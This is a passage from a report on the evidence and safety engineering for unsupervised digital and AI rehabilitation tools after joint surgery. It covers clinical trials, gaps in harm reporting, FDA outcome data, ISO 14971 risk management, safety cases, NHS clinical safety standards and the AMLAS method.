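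IEC 62366-1 covers usability for all medical devices, including software. It sets out a process in which the maker describes the intended patients, users and surroundings, identifies the situations in which a mistake could cause harm, designs the interface to reduce those risks, and runs formative and summative evaluations. The maker keeps the records in a usability engineering file. The standard does not set a pass rate, so the maker still has to justify how many failures are acceptable.

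The standard separates use errors from "abnormal use", which means deliberately acting against the instructions in a way the maker could not reasonably prevent through the interface. Makers have to reduce the risk of use errors, but the standard's process does not cover the risks of abnormal use. This distinction is hard to apply to a "stop" message. A patient who carries on because she did not notice the message has made a use error. If she carries on because the app wrongly told her to stop three times last week, she has acted deliberately, but the maker could have prevented it by reducing false alarms.

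## What trials show about benefit and harm without supervision

People who exercise at home with an app and no therapist seem to do slightly better than people who get usual care. Whether they do as well as people guided by a therapist is mostly unknown. In *Effectiveness of the Self-Directed mHealth Exercise Intervention re.flex*, Dieter, Martus and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no review directly comparing supervised with self-directed digital exercise for knee osteoarthritis. Many trials also record harms too loosely to show that exercising without supervision is safe.

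### Apps with a therapist behind them

Many trials of digital rehabilitation test software and a physiotherapist together. In a trial of hip replacement patients, *The Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of Wearable Sensors* (2026), a physiotherapist set each patient's daily exercises through an app, could change them remotely, and held a weekly video call with the patient. Both groups got the same amount of contact. The trial can therefore show whether wearable sensors add anything to a supervised programme, but not how patients would do without the physiotherapist.

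The label "unsupervised" can also mislead. *Effects of Exercise-Based Telerehabilitation for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) reviews ten trials with 1,354 participants and classes the sessions in nine of them as unsupervised. Two of the ten tested a programme called e-Exercise, so at least one e-Exercise trial is among the nine. Patients in that programme exercised alone at home, but *The Effect and Safety of App-Based Interventions for Populations With Osteoarthritis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also includes about five face-to-face sessions with a physiotherapist.

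### An unsupervised app for knee arthritis

Dieter and colleagues tested the re.flex app, which comes much closer to unsupervised use. Patients strap one motion sensor above the knee and another below it, then try to match their leg's movement to a figure on the screen. The app rates each movement as it happens and gives spoken instructions when a patient does an exercise incorrectly. If a patient enters the highest pain score, the app recommends pausing and contacting a doctor.

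Researchers randomly assigned 195 people with moderate to severe knee osteoarthritis to 12 weeks of re.flex plus usual care, or to usual care alone. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, the re.flex group ended up 4.8 points better off than the usual-care group, with an uncertainty range from 0.7 to 8.9. Physical function improved by 3.9 points more with re.flex, but this difference narrowly missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance.

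It is unclear whether patients would notice a difference of 4.8 points. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 5, and cited published estimates of 5.5 to 8.7 points for the smallest change that matters. They later acknowledged that those estimates describe improvement within one patient and are poorly suited to judging a difference between two groups. Germany lets doctors prescribe apps from an official directory. The committee that decides on listings refused re.flex a permanent place because it doubted that the benefit was clinically relevant.

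Patients' own ratings were much more favourable. In the re.flex group, 61% said they were better overall, compared with 23% of the usual care group. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people given an app and sensors may expect to feel better. The number of times patients could stand up from a chair in 30 seconds, which depends less on expectations, rose by similar amounts in the two groups (1.7 and 1.4).

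Twelve adverse events (unwelcome medical events during the trial) were definitely, probably or possibly linked to re.flex. None was serious, but seven led patients to stop training and four led them to seek medical care. By week 12, 28% of the group had stopped using the app.

These safety results come from carefully selected patients. The researchers examined everyone at a university hospital and turned away people who could not safely exercise alone. They also excluded anyone whose affected knee had already been replaced, so the patient in this report's running example could not have taken part.

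Zhang and colleagues pooled 12 trials of osteoarthritis apps, with 1,410 participants, and found an average pain benefit of 0.36 standard deviations. This is about the same as in the re.flex trial (0.35) and is conventionally considered small. They judged six of the 12 trials at high risk of bias, and the pooled trials included both apps used alone and programmes that involve a therapist.

### Software compared with a therapist

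To test whether an app can replace a therapist, researchers often run a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse the app may be, then check whether the uncertainty range rules out a bigger shortfall. *Effectiveness of Human Versus Computer-Based Instructions for Exercise* (2020) tested an app this way in people with hip osteoarthritis. The main outcome was how able participants felt to control their own training. The estimated gap between app and physiotherapist was within the limit of 0.2 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range extended beyond it, so the trial narrowly failed to show non-inferiority. Participants were also slightly less confident of using the right technique after instruction by the app.

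Therapists have a clearer advantage in getting people to stick to an exercise programme. In *Adherence to in-person and app-based exercise* (2025), 68 people with hip or knee osteoarthritis had either supervised sessions twice a week or an individually tailored programme in an app. The odds of sticking to the programme were 4.2 times as high with supervision, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 12.4.

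After knee replacement, the average patient may not need a therapist to do well. *Not All Patients Need Supervised Physical Therapy After Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Chaudhry, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) pooled randomised trials comparing supervised sessions with unsupervised home exercise. It found no significant long-term differences in patients' own ratings or in how far the knee moved, according to the summary in *Effect of Baseline Values on Inpatient Rehabilitation Outcomes After Total Knee Arthroplasty*. This agrees with the evidence behind NICE's guideline.

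If patients do about as well with home exercise and no therapist, as that result suggests, an app that matches a therapist may add nothing. It is more useful to compare home exercise with and without the app. Researchers in India are running such a trial, TReAT, after knee replacement. Its protocol, *How effective is mHealth-supported home-based post-knee arthroplasty rehabilitation in improving knee function*, specifies 300 patients and a main outcome of knee function at three and six months, and it includes safety among the questions. The evaluation was still under way in September 2026. TReAT may not isolate the effect of software alone, because the protocol presents the app partly as a way of monitoring patients remotely.

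Average results have not persuaded all specialists. A German expert panel considered rehabilitation after surgery to rebuild the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. *ACL rehabilitation after reconstruction* (2026) reports that only 36% of the panel agreed that supervised and unsupervised programmes might be equivalent, although several studies had found no difference between them. Almost all (97%) agreed that combining the two probably improves results. The experts may be protecting their profession's role, but they may also be thinking of the minority of patients who do badly without supervision, whose results an average can hide.

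### Home balance training

Balance exercises have to challenge a person's balance, so the obvious risk is a fall. Because the training is also meant to prevent falls, researchers have a reason to count them in both groups. The balance trials are larger and longer than the knee trials.

*E-health StandingTall balance exercise for fall prevention in older people* (Delbaere, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-year trial of 503 people in Sydney aged 70 or over. Everyone received health education on a tablet, and half also got StandingTall, an app with two hours of balance exercises a week. The app adjusted the difficulty based on how hard participants said the exercises felt. An exercise physiologist visited the app group at home twice in the early weeks, and staff phoned those who fell behind during the first six months. After that, they exercised largely without supervision.

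Neither of the trial's primary outcomes differed significantly between groups. Over the first year, the StandingTall group had 18% fewer falls, but the confidence interval ran from 34% fewer to 2% more. The other primary outcome was the share of people who fell at least once. Over two years, a secondary outcome, the StandingTall group had 16% fewer falls and 20% fewer falls causing injury, and both differences were statistically significant. Three people in the StandingTall group had a total of five falls linked to the programme, and two of those falls happened when they tripped over the equipment. All the injuries were minor.

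The trial of Safe Step, a Swedish exercise app, is closer to what happens when someone downloads a program on their own. Pettersson, Lundin-Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the Safe Step Digital Exercise Program to Prevent Falls*, recruited 1,628 people aged 70 or over, mostly through social media. Enrolment, allocation and questionnaires ran automatically by email, with no home visits. People in the exercise group chose their own ten exercises and decided when to make them harder. Both groups received educational videos, and the control group received nothing else.

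After a year, the exercise group had averaged 2.21 falls per person and the control group 2.41, a difference that chance could easily explain. A smaller share of the exercise group fell at least once (53% against 59.6%). If the app caused this second difference, giving about 15 people access to it would keep one of them from falling during the year.

Thirteen per cent of the exercise group never downloaded the app, and at each check only 9% to 13% of those who answered were doing the recommended 90 minutes a week. The exercise group also lost more people, and if many of those who left had fallen, the app would look more protective than it was. Pettersson and colleagues used statistics to estimate the missing data on falls, but estimates can't fully replace actual reports.

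| Trial | Human contact | Compared with | Main result | Left the trial | Harm linked to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| re.flex, 195 people (Dieter and colleagues) | Examination and introduction at the start | Usual care | Pain 4.8 points better out of 100 | 9% v 6% in 3 months | 12 events, none serious |
| StandingTall, 503 people (Delbaere and colleagues) | Two home visits, early phone calls | Health education | No significant difference in falls at 1 year | 21% v 15% in 2 years | 5 falls, minor injuries |
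| Safe Step, 1,628 people (Pettersson and colleagues) | Almost none | Educational videos | No significant difference in fall rate at 1 year | 20% v 8% in 1 year | 5 people with confirmed falls, no injuries |

*Effectiveness of Mobile Health Application-Based Interventions for Fall Prevention* (2026) pools the two balance trials. The fall rate was 12% lower with an app, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 1% higher, so a modest benefit is likely but not certain. *Innovative approaches to fall prevention in community‐dwelling older adults* (2025) reports a larger reduction in falls, 25% over a year, from another digital programme, an exercise game called smart+step that mixes movement with mental tasks.

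Ordinary health services may find it harder to keep people exercising. *Implementation of a digital exercise programme in health services to prevent falls* reports that when health services in Australia and the UK offered StandingTall to 246 people, participants did an average of 41% of the prescribed exercise, or 39 minutes a week.

An older trial, which used no software, shows why trials of home exercise need to count falls. *A Post-Hospital Home Exercise Program Improved Mobility but Increased Falls* (2014) compared a home exercise programme with no such programme in 340 older people who had been in hospital. The exercisers became more mobile, but they had 177 falls in a year against 123 in the control group, a rate 43% higher. The programme would have looked like a success if the trial had measured only mobility. Frail people just out of hospital are more like patients recovering from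 surgery than StandingTall's fairly healthy volunteers are.

Neither StandingTall nor Safe Step used a camera or sensor to decide when someone was ready for a harder exercise. Their low rates of harm are reassuring about exercising alone, but provide little evidence about the risk of moving to a harder exercise because software measured a joint incorrectly.

### How trials record harm

Many trials do not report on harm. *Effectiveness of digital pain management for older adults with musculoskeletal pain* (2025) found that only 21 of the studies it reviewed (58%) reported on adverse events. Two-thirds of those 21 reported either no events or similar rates in both groups. Among the exceptions, one trial found that falls were more common with digital care (19.4% against 14.6%), while another found that fewer patients receiving digital care went to an emergency department within 90 days (2.5%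 against 8.2%).

Trials can record harms poorly even when a therapist supervises by video. *Safety of videoconferencing for physical rehabilitation and exercise* (2025) found that only 37% of trials of rehabilitation by video call defined what counted as an adverse event, and 42% described how they recorded them. Without a definition, one team may count a sore knee that another ignores, so their totals cannot be compared.

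Even within one trial, the reported rate of harm can depend heavily on how researchers count it. In the Safe Step trial, 38 people (4.7% of the exercise group) reported on a monthly questionnaire that they had fallen while exercising, but only five (0.6%) confirmed it when the researchers followed up. Some of the 38 had probably misread the question. Relying on the questionnaire alone would have produced a rate nearly eight times as high.

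Totals can also hide differences in severity. *Behaviour change techniques in eHealth interventions for older, frail, or sarcopenic adults* (2026) covers programmes for older people, including those who are frail or have lost muscle. The average number of adverse events per person was almost the same with digital programmes (0.15) as without (0.14). But where studies gave the severity, 15 of 138 events in the digital groups were serious, compared with 3 of 58 in the control groups. Studies differed in what they recorded and many left severity out, so this is not good evidence that the programmes caused serious harm. It is still a reason to keep better records, particularly as none of the studies described any safety monitoring beyond oversight by the researchers.

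Reviewers sometimes treat limited data as proof of safety. Zhang and colleagues concluded that osteoarthritis apps are safe after finding no significant difference in adverse events. They estimated that the odds of an adverse event were 33% higher with an app, with an uncertainty range from 16% lower to more than double. This result is compatible with either a safe product or one that causes many minor injuries.

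Small trials can report harm properly, although the size of their groups remains a problem. *Digital Physiotherapeutic Ankle-Specific Training System for Patients With Chronic Ankle Instability* (2025), a trial of digital training after ankle surgery, lists every type of adverse event in both groups of 42, including types that no patient had. Four patients in the digital group and five in the physiotherapy group had adverse events. Three in each group had serious ones, none of which the researchers linked to the treatment.

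### The rule of three

When a study finds no serious events, the true rate may still be above zero. A simple calculation gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. If each patient has a probability *p* of a serious event, the chance that none of *n* patients has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a study records no serious events, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the true event rate of about 3 divided by the number of patients. For 525 patients, the limit is 3 ÷ 525, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a product used by 100,000 people would cause about 570 serious events, yet a study of 525 patients would have a 1 in 20 chance of recording none.

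| Patients, none with a serious event | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 42 (the digital group after ankle surgery) | 7% |
| 98 (the re.flex group) | 3% |
| 525 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For the ankle and re.flex trials, these limits apply to serious events caused by the treatment. The rule assumes that the researchers would have found every event and that future users will resemble the people in the study. If sicker patients dropped out, or nobody asked about hospital visits, the real limit is higher.

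The rule is also of little help with complications that occur even without the software. NICE's experts put acute complications after hip and knee replacement at 1% to 2%, so some should occur in a study of 525 patients. Researchers need a comparison group to learn whether an app causes more of them or delays their treatment. They would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 1% to 2%, and none of the trials described here is that large.

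### The RecovryAI study

RecovryAI's chat assistant is designed for patients recovering at home from a hip or knee replacement, the group this report is most concerned with. *3 orthopedic practices complete FDA AI study* (Becker's Spine Review, 31 July 2026) reported that the company had finished the patient phase of a 15-month study at three American orthopaedic providers. The study enrolled 525 patients, who had more than 43,200 conversations with the assistant. Orthopaedic surgeons independently reviewed the conversations, and the company plans to submit more than 129,000 assessments to the FDA. A separate retrospective analysis covers 579 other patients.

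These figures come from RecovryAI and describe the study's size. The company does not seem to have published any results, such as how often the surgeons disagreed with the assistant or how many patients had complications.

The volume is large, at about 82 conversations per patient and three assessments per conversation. Reviewing so many should show how often the assistant gives bad advice in response to what patients actually type, including mistakes that occur only once in thousands of replies. This is much better than testing it on invented cases. If the assessments also rate how serious each mistake is, they will be more useful than a single accuracy figure. A surgeon quoted by the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) said that some studies had found chatbot answers more than 90% accurate compared with surgeons' answers. Even at 99%, about 430 of these conversations would contain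 a wrong answer, and a wrong answer about blood clots would matter much more than one about bathing.

But a surgeon reading a conversation sees only what the patient wrote. If a patient never mentions her swollen calf, the assistant's advice about a sore leg may look reasonable. The transcript also cannot show whether she followed the advice, and a patient who stopped using the assistant when she became ill leaves no conversation to review. To find these failures, researchers would have to use hospital records or follow-up calls to check what happened to all 525 patients, then review what the assistant had told those who became ill.

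At a complication rate of 1% to 2%, only about 5 to 10 of the 525 patients would have had an acute complication. Even if there were eight and the assistant recognised every one, it could still be missing up to 31% of such cases, by the same reasoning that leads to the rule of three. The 43,200 conversations do not reduce this uncertainty, because most come from patients who were recovering normally.

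The 579 earlier patients could provide a comparison, depending on what the company measured. A similar study illustrates the difficulties. Concentra AI's *An Open Label Data Collection Study of My Connect Post-Op* describes a plan to enrol 200 joint replacement patients in a 30-day test of a chat tool and compare them, using medical records, with about 200 past patients from the same site. The people testing the tool must own a smartphone, speak English and have no diagnosed psychiatric disorder. They may well recover differently from the past patients even without the tool, a problem that random assignment would have avoided.

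If the surgeons read the conversations while patients were still recovering, they could have stepped in when the advice was wrong. The study would then show how safe the assistant is with a surgeon supervising it.

### Flok Health's results

Flok Health already treats back pain without a clinician in most cases. NHS Lothian, a Scottish health board, reports that more than 1,000 NHS staff with back pain referred themselves to the service in a series of three-month pilots between May and December 2023. It also reports that 86% of participants said their symptoms improved during treatment. Everyone who answered a survey rated the experience at least as good as seeing a human physiotherapist, and 57% thought it was better.

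The pilots had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 86% would have improved without Flok. Some certainly would have, because back pain often improves by itself. In the re.flex trial, 23% of people with long-standing knee arthritis felt better after three months of usual care alone, and back pain tends to change more than arthritis does. People who gave up on the service may also have been less likely to answer the survey.

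Health Tech World's *England's first AI-run NHS physio clinic halves back pain waiting list* (2025) describes a later, larger test in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, where more than 2,500 patients used Flok during a 12-week scheme in 2025. Waiting times for back pain fell by 55%, according to Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list*. IT Brief UK reports that 80% of patients rated the service as equivalent to or better than ordinary physiotherapy. That is a good score, though lower than the unanimous result among NHS staff. Some drop should be expected when a service must work for everyone.

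The shorter wait benefits patients who would otherwise have spent months in a queue, but it measures only access, and the figure comes from the NHS trust that ran the scheme. No independent evaluation of Flok's effect on pain, or of its safety, seems to have been published.

The evidence on safety has the bigger gap. NHS Lothian describes one pilot patient who was sent to another service for urgent care, so the checks caught at least one urgent case. To learn how many the software missed, researchers would have to trace the patients it treated through hospital and GP records. If they traced all 2,500 Cambridgeshire patients and found no missed emergencies, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.12%, or one in 830. The NHS holds these records, and tracing patients through them would be much cheaper than a new trial.

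### Patient outcomes and FDA-cleared devices

The lack of outcome data extends well beyond rehabilitation. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved up to 5 December 2025. For each device, the study searched for registered trials, then for results and publications.

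A search found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Twelve trials had posted results, and twelve had led to peer-reviewed publications. Only three trials had a main outcome centred on patients, such as survival, serious illness, daily function or quality of life. In 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials.

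The title overstates what the search could establish. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, some of which they could not open in full. They did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they could not see companies' private data. At least three devices have therefore been tested on patient outcomes, and probably somewhat more. They also did not compare AI devices with devices that do not use AI, many of which also reach the market without outcome trials.

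Other counts also suggest that few AI devices are tested in trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found six randomised trials among 691 devices cleared up to 2023. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found that 8.6% of orthopaedic AI devices reported a formal clinical trial and 22.8% reported no clinical testing.

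It is less clear how far this applies to home tools. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, and when software helps a radiologist read a scan, a specialist reviews its output before it affects the patient. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record which devices work without a clinician, so their data cannot show whether unsupervised products have better or worse evidence. The list also leaves out apps that the FDA has never reviewed. Exercise apps are easier to test on patient outcomes than scan-reading software, because users can report within weeks whether they have less pain. The re.flex trial measured such outcomes with fewer than 200 people.

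## How a safety case is built when no clinician is present

A manufacturer cannot run a trial large enough to rule out every rare harm, so it also has to use the product's design to argue that it is safe. It lists the ways the product could hurt someone, shows what prevents each one, and states the risks that remain. When a physiotherapist checks every reading, the manufacturer can count on them to catch some of the software's mistakes, but unsupervised use requires another way to catch them.

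### Risk management under ISO 14971

Makers usually organise this work around ISO 14971, a standard that regulators in many countries recognise and that covers both software and hardware. The current edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (International Organization for Standardization, 2019).

The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to a hazard. For the patient with the new knee, the hazard is exercise that her knee cannot yet tolerate. The hazardous situation begins when she starts the exercise, and the harm might be a reopened wound.

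*Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide from the consultancy Johner Institute, describes wrong information as a link in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. A reading that is 5 degrees too high is not itself a hazard in this sense, because a number cannot injure anyone.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the earlier example, an unbiased app wrongly passed a knee at 85 degrees about 16% of the time. If 5% of patients who move on too early have a setback, the probability of harm is 0.16 × 0.05, or 0.8%, which means 8 in every 1,000 patients with a knee at 85 degrees. The 5% is invented, and a real maker may struggle to replace it with a measured figure because few studies have followed patients whom an app advanced too soon.

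A rate of 8 in 1,000 might be acceptable if the harm is a knee that swells for two days, but it would not be if the harm is a clot that reaches the lung. ISO requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level, so two makers can follow the standard and accept different amounts of harm.

Risk control means reducing a risk to the level the maker has set, or keeping it there. Under the standard, a safer design is preferable to a protective feature, which is preferable to a warning. For example, removing one-legged balancing from the programme is better than detecting a wobble, which is better than displaying "take care". The maker then evaluates the remaining, or residual, risk for each hazard and for the product as a whole, and checks whether the controls have created new risks. If an app repeatedly withholds a reading, for instance, the patient may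 guess.

Makers also have to consider foreseeable misuse by lay users, such as a husband with a sprained knee borrowing his wife's app. But the ISO standard does not cover whether to use a device in a particular procedure. ISO notes that some of these decisions need a qualified practitioner who knows the patient's state of health or the patient's own opinion. When anyone can download an app, there may be no such practitioner.

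### Guidance for machine learning

The British Standards Institution (BSI) and AAMI, its American counterpart for medical equipment, wrote a guide to applying the ISO 14971 risk management process to software that learns from data. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), known as 34971, leaves that process unchanged but adds hazards that are new or greater with machine learning, including poor training data, bias, and software that acts with little or no clinician oversight.

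One of its examples is a system trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software learned to identify wolves by the snow. A model that assesses whether patients are ready for harder exercise could make a similar mistake if developers had filmed recovered patients in a gym and patients early in recovery beside a bed. It might perform well in tests on similar videos but give wrong results for patients who exercise in a bedroom.

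In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, international guidance on the same subject. In the final draft, which drew on the AAMI text, ISO called human oversight critical for devices that can choose a treatment and carry it out with little user action. It also advised makers to decide before testing what criteria a product must meet, so that the results cannot influence them. A maker that chose its cut-off during the analysis, as Yue and colleagues did for failed readings, would weaken its safety evidence.

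The ISO guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. A company with a chat assistant for surgical patients can still follow ISO 14971, but it has to work out for itself how to handle an assistant that gives different advice to two people with the same symptoms.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A risk file can list hundreds of hazards and controls without explaining why the controls make the product safe enough, so the safety case provides that explanation. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 led other industries to adopt it.

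Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin infusion pump as an example. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and documents define "pump", "adequately safe" and "routine use". The argument is that the pump is safe if the maker has adequately addressed each credible hazard, so the main claim is split into smaller claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. These are split further until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly.

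Hawkins then looks for ways the argument could be wrong. Users might not follow the guide, or the list of hazards might be incomplete. In the example, the developers receive a report of an allergic reaction, which was not on the list, and add a new branch to the argument.

The knee app's claim might be that version 3 is acceptably safe for adults who have had a first knee replacement, whose surgical team has cleared them to exercise alone, and who use the app at home on a supported phone. A version for people with arthritis would need a different claim and some different evidence. The table lists four hazards the argument would have to address.

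| What goes wrong | Cause | Controls | Evidence needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reading is too high and the patient progresses too early | Badly placed phone; misplaced joint | Image checks; several readings on different days; pain and swelling questions | Errors in recent surgical patients filming themselves at home; setbacks after the app advances them | A phone in the same bad position every day repeats the same error |
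| A blood clot is taken for ordinary soreness | The camera cannot detect it; the patient does not mention a swollen calf | Direct questions before each session; stop rule; advice to get urgent care; escalation | Share of confirmed clots that the questions flag; time from alert to call | Clots without symptoms; wrong answers; patients who stop opening the app |
| The patient falls during a balance exercise | Exercise too hard; dizziness; nothing to hold | Questions about past falls; support within reach; small steps in difficulty | Falls counted in a trial with a comparison group | Some falls, including in people who live alone and cannot reach a phone |
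| Someone outside the tested group uses the app | Optimistic answers; a shared phone; an unclear description of who it is for | Eligibility check, ideally by the surgical team; refusal to start | A self-selection study that includes many unsuitable people | People who give false answers to get access |

The clot is the hardest of these to control, because better measurement of the knee does nothing to prevent it. It could even make matters worse, since a patient whose knee is bending well may take "on course" to mean that her sore calf is normal. The app should therefore ask about symptoms before it shows any result, and should not describe her overall recovery based on a knee angle.

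### Checks before a reading

**Eligibility screening** replaces the physiotherapist's first decision about who should exercise alone. The app can ask about the operation, its date, recent falls, dizziness and other illnesses. A stronger design has the surgical team issue an access code at discharge, which relies less on patients' own answers. The app should also repeat the questions, because a patient who was suitable in week two may have fallen by week four.

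**Image-quality checks** can confirm before measurement that the video shows only one person, includes the hip, knee and ankle, and has enough light and enough frames per second. They should test whether each joint is inside the picture rather than rely on the software's confidence score, which can stay high after a joint has left the picture. The software can also check that the thigh and shin each stay the same length from one frame to the next. Bones do not change length, so a thigh that suddenly looks 20% shorter means that the leg has turned or the software has misplaced a joint. None of these checks reliably detects a joint position that is wrong by the same amount in every frame.

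**Abstention** means withholding a reading or instruction when the software's uncertainty is too high. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* similarly recommends that a model given unfamiliar data should either still be able to make a prediction or flag a safety warning.

Suppose the knee app advances patients at 95 degrees or more, holds them back below 85, and makes no decision in between. With the same unbiased errors as in the earlier example, it would rarely advance a patient whose true angle is 85 degrees, but it would make no decision for that patient almost half the time. That is tolerable only if the patient has something useful to do next. The app might keep her on the same exercises and ask for another video the next day, then offer a call with a physiotherapist after three results without a decision.

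Refusals can also recur in the same people, as failed readings did in Yue and colleagues' study. A maker should count refusals by patient as well as overall, because an app that refuses 5% of readings might be refusing every reading from one patient in twenty.

**Conservative progression** means the app requires more evidence to advance a patient than to move her back. It could require readings on three separate days, low pain and no new swelling before it advances her, then raise only one exercise by one level. It could move her back after a single bad day. This delays progress, and a patient who exercises too gently for weeks may be left with a stiff knee, so the maker needs to track the patients the app holds back as well as those it advances.

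### Symptom questions and stop rules

Symptom questions work best when they are specific. "How are you feeling?" leaves the patient to decide what matters, and people in the Oxford trial of chatbots often left out important information. A patient is less likely to answer "Is one calf more swollen than the other?" incorrectly, although she may still assume that her operation caused the swelling.

A stop rule ends the session whatever the other measurements show. For the knee app, the triggers might be chest pain, breathlessness, a newly swollen calf, a leaking wound, a fall or pain of 7 out of 10. A fixed rule is better here than a learned model or a chat assistant, because the maker can test every trigger. No other part of the software should be able to override it. The message also has to tell the patient what to do next, because stopping could mean resting until tomorrow or calling an ambulance.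 She should not be able to clear the message by restarting the app.

Every such rule trades missed cases against false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients develop a clot in the first month. A narrow rule alerts staff only when the calf is both swollen and painful, while a broad rule alerts them to either symptom. The sensitivities and specificities below are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
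|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity | 60%, 95% | 90%, 70% |
| Clots flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Clots missed | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 50 | 297 |
| Total alerts | 56 | 306 |
| Clots reached if staff can answer 100 alerts in time | 6 | About 3 |

The broad rule finds three more clots, with about 82 extra false alarms for each. Many clinicians would accept that, because a missed clot can kill, while a false alarm leads to a phone call and perhaps a scan. But if staff using the broad rule can answer only 100 alerts in time, and take them in no particular order, they reach about a third of the clots it flags and protect fewer patients than they would with the narrower rule. More staff would solve this, and sorting the alerts by urgency might too.

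A specificity as low as 70% is plausible because patients answer the app's questions every day. If each day's answers were independent, a false alarm rate of only 1.2% a day would give about 30% of healthy patients at least one false alarm within a month.

### Escalation to a person

Escalation protects a patient only if someone acts on it. The safety case should name the person or post on duty, set a time limit for each level of urgency, and specify who takes over if nobody responds. If a wound looks redder than it did the day before, the joint replacement nurse might have until noon the next day to call. For chest pain, even a 15-minute wait for a call is too long, so the app should send the patient straight to emergency care and also alert the nurse.

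An alert sent to an unstaffed inbox records that the software detected a problem but does not change the patient's care, so it is not a risk control. It can also be worse than no alert, because a patient who reads "we have told your care team" may wait until Monday for a call instead of phoning the clinic. If nobody is on duty, the app should show this and direct the patient to a service that is open.

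The patient also needs to know that someone has responded to an alert. The app can tell her when a named person has taken up her case, and what to do if she hears nothing by a given time. The maker can test this cheaply by sending dummy alerts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and on public holidays, then timing the replies. In Hawkins's scheme this is an operational argument, which developers write before release, although some of the evidence for it arrives only when the product is in use.

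### The NHS clinical safety standards

England's health service has required something like this since 2009. Two standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018. Makers must run a proportionate risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, describes these officers as clinical staff trained in digital safety.

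A maker can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each hospital or clinic needs its own DCB0160 assessment. This matters for the knee app because one hospital may have a nurse answering alerts at weekends and another may not. If a patient downloads the app outside the NHS, there is no adopting organisation to carry out that assessment.

According to NHS England's review, health bodies must currently only "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is legally required. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers. Its public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

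Participants in the review's focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory and add stricter requirements for high-risk products. They found that the standards did not fully cover AI or monitoring after a product goes into use, and thought existing enforcement methods were too weak.

Oskrochi and colleagues' figures support that last complaint. They sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the digital tools with assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The study counted each installation separately, so a popular product can appear many times, and some tools do clerical work. A tool without these documents is not necessarily unsafe. But no central body monitors compliance, and a hospital without a safety case for the knee app may not have decided who will respond to its alerts.

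### The AMLAS method

The NHS standards leave open how to argue that a machine learning model is safe. A team at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which might look like this for the knee app's pose estimation model:

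1. Scoping: the developers decide which of the app's safety requirements depend on the model. One is that the app must not advance a patient whose knee is not ready.
2. Safety requirements: they turn this into something measurable, such as "no more than 2% of readings may be over 5 degrees too high".
3. Data: they collect videos that match the real use, including swollen knees, dressings, loose clothing and badly placed phones.
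4. Learning: they train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification: they test it against the requirements on data they did not use in training.
6. Deployment: they build it into the app and test the whole system in realistic conditions.

Each stage produces part of the written argument, and the developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. If the model overestimates the bend in bandaged knees, they may need to collect more videos of bandaged knees or narrow their claim about who can use the app.

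The absence of a clinician affects the safety case from its first stage. In their cancer screening example, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record how much an independent clinician checks the system's output, because that check can justify a less demanding requirement for the model. Without a clinician, either the model has to perform better or another control, such as the symptom questions, has to reduce more of the risk.

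AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, and mainly models that developers train on labelled examples before release. It is less suited to a chat assistant. It can support the claim that the 85-degree measurement is accurate enough, but the escalation rota needs a separate argument.

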